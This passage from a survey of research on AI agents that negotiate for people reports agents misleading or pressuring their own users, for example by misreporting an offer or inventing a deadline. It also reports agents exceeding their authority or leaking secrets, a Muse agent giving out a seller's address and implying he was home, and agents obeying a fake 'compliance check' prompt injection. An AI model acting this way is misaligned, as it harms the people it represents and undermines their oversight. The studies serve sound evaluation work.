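Across 90 such markets, replacing the order of preference with exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gain from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum. The change helped weaker traders. GPT-6 Luna's gain rose from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent and Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact values led sellers to ask for more and most models' buyers to offer less, so good trades failed. Opus 5.5's gain fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent and Grok 4.7's from 97.4 to 62.1.

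Exact values help an agent find a good trade, but they also show how much it can demand from the other side. With only two goods, the order of preference is usually enough to find the best swap, so exact values mainly encourage the agent to demand more. With ten goods there are far more possible swaps, and exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models. A mediator with exact values also came close to the best possible trades.

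Agents that want to share information can still share the wrong kind. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a task in which one agent knows what a customer ordered, another knows what arrived, and they have to decide whether the two match. Exchanging only their estimates of the chance of a match can leave them in the same position as Aaronson's Alice and Bob, who each saw one coin and could say only that the odds were even. Pairs that combined probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right. When the agents shared the specifications instead, the two main models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, got all 60 right. These agents had the same goal, but a bargainer may have reasons to keep its specifications secret.

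### A supply contract with one secret

Both agents in the stone game have private information, which makes it hard to work out how ideal bargainers would play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a game in which only one agent does. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60 each. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

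The secret matters because a contract that is profitable for one buyer can lose money for another. A buyer that pays 3,000 for 80 units makes a profit of about 1,560 if demand is high. If demand is low, it sells about 40 units for a total of 2,400 and loses 600.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a mathematical benchmark of perfectly rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If the buyer proposes first, these players settle at once. If the seller proposes first, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. On average, these players need 1.25 rounds to agree.

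The full study covers 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When each model bargained with a copy of itself in the main experiment, the agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain, but took 2.98 rounds. After discounting for the delay at the rates in their instructions, they captured 66 per cent, against 96 per cent for the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, since language models can exchange offers in seconds. The delay would matter if a person had to approve every offer.

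The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the gain (98.9 against 91.0 per cent). The stronger agents seem to use the extra rounds to search for a better contract, whereas optimists in Yildiz's models wait in order to get a larger share.

The agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. The weakest models still accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. These contracts lie outside the acceptable set, so a high rate of agreement can mean that agents are accepting contracts they should refuse.

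How often agents reach a deal is a poor measure of how good their deals are. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business for a year, only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, but the models differed in how much of the available price reduction they obtained. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81.

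In Liang and Xu's experiment, the division of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When the strongest models of two companies bargained with each other, swapping the roles of buyer and seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

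The patience stated in the instructions had a larger effect than any of this, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. A principal can therefore change its share by telling its agent to act more or less patient than the principal really is. The best level of patience to state depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

### Knowing who the saboteur is

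An agent may also learn something useful about another party and then fail to act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had 1,024 possible deals, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and they could remember only these scores in the next one.

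The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, honest agents in groups with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82 per cent of assessments. Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Every game had at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept, and they could have passed any of these without the saboteur.

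When the researchers added advice on how to use the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent in groups with one hard bargainer. Gemini benefited less, even though its scores could be more accurate. To test whether the advice helped only by improving the scores, the researchers gave agents with the advice scores that Grok agents had formed without it. Agreement in the same groups was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than with the scores alone. Advice with random scores made no significant difference.

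Most failed deals fell one vote short because an honest agent rejected a good proposal in the hope of a better one, and the saboteur rejected it too. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games and up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The honest agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

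Some other models agreed much more readily. GPT-5.4 Mini with its reasoning turned off reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but often by accepting less than its own minimum. The researchers counted 67.8 per cent as invalid for this reason.

### Agreeing without a word

If two agents have the same information and the same goal, they may not need to talk. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* with simulated robots that each have to reach a different goal on a grid. Suppose two robots both want goal G. The first is 3 steps from G and 5 from goal H. The second is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team finishes in 8 steps if the first robot takes G, but in only 5 if the second does. Each robot's agent separately names the robot that should have G.

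Seven small open models were tested on 8,511 such conflicts. Gemma 4 12B agreed with its copies at the first attempt in 99.0 per cent of them. Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Ministral 3 8B and Phi-4 14B also agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B agreed in 70.7 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 60.6 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent that two agents would reach by guessing. With Gemma 4 12B, the team finished in 13.78 steps on average, compared with 14.06 when the lowest-numbered robot always won and a best possible average of 13.17.

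Several conditions made agreement easier for these agents. They saw the same map and costs, they were copies of one model, and their instructions included this information. The form of the question also helped. Although the robots have to do different things, the agents only have to give the same answer, which copies of a model are good at. The stone game has no such question, so each agent has to decide for itself what to leave for the other.

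### Different models, mostly the same concepts

Agents from different companies can often work together without practice. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) had coding agents write programs to play cooperative games, then paired programs written by different agents. The study found that the programs stayed compatible and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair.

Language models that choose their moves directly can have trouble sharing information with a partner. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sees either a cat or a dog and can signal to its partner with a light. Most of the models used the light in a way that conveyed no information. For example, Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

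Pairs of different models can also have the same weaknesses as pairs of copies of one model. Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another, and exact values lowered the gains from auctions in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

All these agents can understand each other's descriptions of the task. The agents in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) come closer to having separate internal models, because each builds its own map of the objects it has seen or heard about. But both maps use the same list of objects and names, so neither agent ever has to explain to the other what an object is.

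Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, came closer to testing a difference in description. Two agents planned a menu for guests. In one version, each agent had part of a table of numbers. In another, each had partial descriptions of the guests' tastes in ordinary language, which could describe the same fact in different ways. With numbers, a pair of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6 out of 100, and a single agent with all the information scored 96.7. With descriptions, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7.

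This may not show that differences in description reduced the agents' understanding, because the pair produced a valid menu in only 60 per cent of cases and every invalid menu scored zero. Its valid menus averaged about 93, so the agents seem to have understood the guests' tastes well enough when they produced one. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 are better evidence of a loss in understanding. DeepSeek-V3.2 pairs produced a valid menu 93 per cent of the time, but those menus averaged only about 84, compared with 92.5 for a single agent.

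Even here, both agents have the concept of disliking fish. To test a difference in concepts, researchers would need, for example, a shipper's agent that can't represent ripeness. An ordinary language model has already learned the word, so they could instead train two agents separately, one on temperatures and delivery times and the other on the colour and softness of fruit, and then have them negotiate a contract.

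## Trials of AI agents negotiating for different principals

In the experiment by Yao, Zou and Hawkins, the agents that shared wood and stone knew exactly how many points each project would earn. An agent that negotiates for a person is seldom told so clearly what that person wants. It has to form a model of its principal's wishes, often from a short conversation, and judge every offer by that model. Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning skips this step by assuming the agent already knows each principal's utilities and beliefs.

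Two agents can therefore agree on a deal that one of their principals would refuse. Suppose contract X pays the grower well but sends the trucks before the seasonal pickers arrive, so the grower values X at only 2. The grower never mentions the pickers to the agent, so the agent values X at 6 based on the price. With the other numbers unchanged, X's Nash product is (6 − 3) × (7 − 2) = 15 and Z's is 4, so the agents sign X. The grower gets 2, but would have got 3 with no deal. Both agents bargained well, and both would honestly tell a mediator that X was acceptable.

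People may still accept this risk to avoid the work of negotiating. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how people weigh the quality of a decision against the effort of making it.

### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegation with real goods. In December 2025, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They couldn't consult the employees, and nobody had to approve a deal.

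Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead. The employees did not know until the end which market was real. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

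The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as the seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. The agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price difference may come from Opus agents finding better opportunities.

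The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4, but other answers also suggest that the employees noticed little difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

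Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. However, Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's instructions do affect how their agents perform.

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had an excellent model of his taste but no information about what he owned, and a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. Another agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, made up a story about having just moved house. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online.

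The trial shows that agents can complete many small deals without help and leave most people satisfied. Most participants said they would take part again, though the published averages do not show how many of the 186 deals somebody would have refused if asked. The setting was also unusually favourable. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues at one company, which sells the models it was testing. Since every agent ran on a Claude model, they probably shared most of their concepts. If one agent described a bike as needing "a little TLC", the other would have understood much the same thing. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how agents with different ontologies would manage.

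### What an agent learns in five minutes

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well the agents understood their principals. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's.

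The agent put two books in the same order as its principal 61 per cent of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so it got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the agent still got nearly 40 per cent of pairs wrong.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment cannot show this kind of loss, because they gave each agent a fixed payoff so that they could compare its play with a mathematical ideal. A model that does well in such a test may still represent someone poorly when it has to guess what they want.

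### What an agent owes its principal

An agent may fail to follow even clear instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test that takes its standards from the law on human agents. It has 252 situations, such as disputing a bill, recovering a deposit or selling a bicycle, and the other side uses seven different tactics in each.

The principal gives the agent two prices. An agent selling a bicycle, for example, may accept $400 or more on its own authority, must never accept less than $350, and must ask the principal about anything in between. It may also hold private facts, or documents that it needs permission to share. In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal raises the minimum during the talks. In 10 per cent, no deal meets the principal's final terms, so the agent should walk away.

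Liu counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* if the agent breaches none of three duties and gets the right outcome, which is a deal within its instructions if one is possible and no deal otherwise. The table shows how often the 17 models committed each kind of breach, from the best model to the worst.

| Duty | Breach | Share of negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit | 1–26% |
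| Authority | Accepting a deal in the ask-first range, or sharing a protected document, without approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis or an account balance | 3–33% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a weakness, such as a deadline or a lack of alternatives | 0–13% |

The models' rate of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, while a simple program with fixed rules reached 92 per cent. The program shares useful evidence, keeps secrets, appeals to a higher level when told that an offer is final, and asks before accepting anything in the ask-first range. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Liu wrote the program knowing how the test labels its sensitive documents.

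The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48 per cent of these involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The share ranged from 18 per cent for the best model to 96 per cent for the worst. Liu's figures for each model imply that only about 8 per cent of the agreements were worse than the principal's limit, meaning the worst terms the principal would accept. Far more often, the agent gave away information or skipped a required approval, and 29 per cent of the agreements with a breach still gave the principal better terms than the limit.

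The agents had more trouble when the principal raised the minimum during the talks. Fifteen per cent of the agreements reached afterwards fell below the new minimum. Most of these would have met the old one, so the agents were working from an outdated model of what their principals wanted.

An agent that reveals its limit can lose as much as one that misjudges it. In one negotiation, an internet provider's agent offered a $140 credit on a bill. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and got $145. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit to the rule-based program's messages, the program's average fell from 70 per cent of the possible gain to none. The opponent in this test was a script that always exploits a revealed limit, which current language models often fail to do.

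In some negotiations, the other side also tried to take control of the agent by sending a fake instruction, such as a "compliance check" demanding a passport number. Models followed the fake instruction in 5 to 57 per cent of these cases. Of the tactics that changed only the other side's words, this one caused the most breaches. False deadlines and invented legal limits made little difference.

Liu tested only models with downloadable weights and at most about 120 billion parameters, and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The strongest commercial models might do much better.

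### Honest agents in honest auctions

Under some procedures, such as a posted price, honesty serves each party's interests whatever the others do, but a language model might not act on those interests. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout behave as the theory recommends.

Three agents in an auction value an item at 40, 65 and 90. Each submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their true value, the third agent wins and pays 65. Its own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't gain by misreporting its value.

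Both models gave the item to the right agent in all 30 of their auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90. Llama 3.1 8B bid exactly 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a procedure's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language-model agents.

The wrong bids did no harm in these auctions, because 75 and 100 both beat 65, but they could in others. If the item is worth 90, an agent that bids 75 against a rival's 80 misses a profit of 10, and one that bids 100 against a rival's 95 wins but overpays by 5. Checking only who won these auctions would not reveal the problem, so a firm that switched models might not notice that its agents had become less reliable.

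An honest agent can still bid the wrong amount for its principal. An auction can give the agent a reason to report what it believes the item is worth to its principal, but it does not correct that belief. If the agent believes the item is worth 100 and the principal would say 90, the agent's honest bid is 100.

The same researchers tested bargaining over two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent values the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other values them the reverse way. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. If they split both goods evenly, it is 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

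When agents conversed freely, pairs that reached a deal got 75 per cent of the best total with Llama 3.1 and 76 per cent with Llama 4. With a fixed format for offers and acceptances, every pair agreed. Llama 4's result rose to 84 per cent, while Llama 3.1's barely changed, at 76. Adding software that rejected invalid messages made the results vary less but hardly changed their average. Rules about the form of an offer can prevent confusion over whether the parties have a deal, but the agents still have to discover that their priorities differ.

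In a third test, three agents tried to divide five tasks and succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Because of a programming error, agents that should have talked freely received strict formatting rules, so this result is weak evidence. Both models are also far behind those now in use, and both come from Meta.

A clearer explanation of the rules may help. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied agents that had to rank schools under a procedure in which honest ranking is always the best choice. Errors in their complete rankings fell from 4.2 per cent with the standard explanation to 0.2 per cent with one called "rejection safety". In this kind of procedure, a rejection from one school does not hurt an applicant's chances at the next, so applicants have no reason to leave out a school that is unlikely to accept them.

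### Agents that the public can use

Companies now sell or give away agents that act for ordinary people. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. It can book, buy and negotiate on a user's behalf, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Muse soon reached the top of Apple's App Store (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts*, 2026).

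OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can look for a cheaper internet deal or claim a refund. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), a Dot finds that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Since November, some American users have also been able to let their Dots pay through a digital wallet. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, although some retailers ban AI agents from their sites.

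There seem to be no published figures on how well either agent bargains. The available sources are mostly company announcements and news reports, including one about a sale that went wrong.

*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that in late September, Matt Robb of Toronto was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Robb was out, but Muse's messages suggested that he was at home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

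Meta began an investigation. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. If so, Muse and Robb had different models of what he had authorised, even though he may have been happy with the price. One case can't show how common such misunderstandings are, but this one shows that an agent needs to know what its principal has permitted as well as what its principal wants.

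### Stopping a wrong guess before it binds

A principal can set limits that software enforces outside the language model. If the grower sets a minimum price, the software can refuse to sign anything below it, however confused the agent is. Liu tried such a guard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. It removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not significantly raise the rate of faithful success, because the agent kept revealing secrets in its messages.

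A limit also covers only what the principal thought to limit. The second snowboard was within its buyer's budget, and no minimum price would rule out contract X, because the agent had overlooked the date.

An ask-first range gives the agent some freedom but sends doubtful cases back to the principal. Suppose an agent expects a purchase to leave its principal $20 better off, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the principal already owns the item and would lose $80. Asking would prevent an average loss of $8, so it is worthwhile if the principal values the time and trouble of answering at less than $8. But an agent with a wrong model of its principal may put that 10 per cent chance at zero and not ask. It is safer for the principal to set the range in advance, in terms the agent can't misjudge, such as any purchase over $50 or any message that includes an address.

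No single range will suit everybody. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) asked 15 people to judge 270 cases in which an agent might buy something without asking. Most cases had four or five judges. They disagreed about when the agent could go ahead, even though those judging the same case worked from the same description of a shopper. They were playing a role, so they might judge their own purchases differently. But the finding suggests that an agent shouldn't treat knowing what someone likes as permission to buy it.

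The most direct remedy for an agent's wrong model of its principal is to make deals binding only once the principal approves them. The principal can then judge each deal by their own model. The grower would see the collection date in contract X, remember the pickers and refuse. The agents' agreement is then a proposal, which takes effect only if both principals prefer it to no deal.

This works only if the principal sees the real terms. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to see what changes when a user can advise the agent and must approve the deal. Another language model simulated the users, who could see their own agent's messages to them but not its talks with the other side.

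Parties with a user got payoffs that were 13.7 per cent higher on average. About half of that gain remained when the user gave advice only at the start. It vanished when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so a user who approves everything without giving any information adds little. Most of the gain came from games about a single price, where one side can do better only if the other does worse. The gain was close to zero in two games where the parties had to find a good exchange of several goods.

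The agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of the games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Agents with a user also misled or improperly pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without one. None of this was linked to better results. It would be safer if the software that records the contract showed its terms directly to the user, so that approval doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

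Approval also takes time, especially if a person has to answer every offer. Asking only about the final deal is quicker, but some harm happens before then. By the time Robb could have approved the sale of the keyboard, the buyer already had his address. The agent therefore needs separate permission to reveal private information before it sends the message.

Confirmation also cannot recover a deal that the agent turned down by mistake. If the grower's agent had undervalued contract Z at 2, it would have refused Z, and the grower would never have heard of it. An agent could guard against this by showing its principal a few rejected offers, preferably while they are still open, and asking whether any look good.
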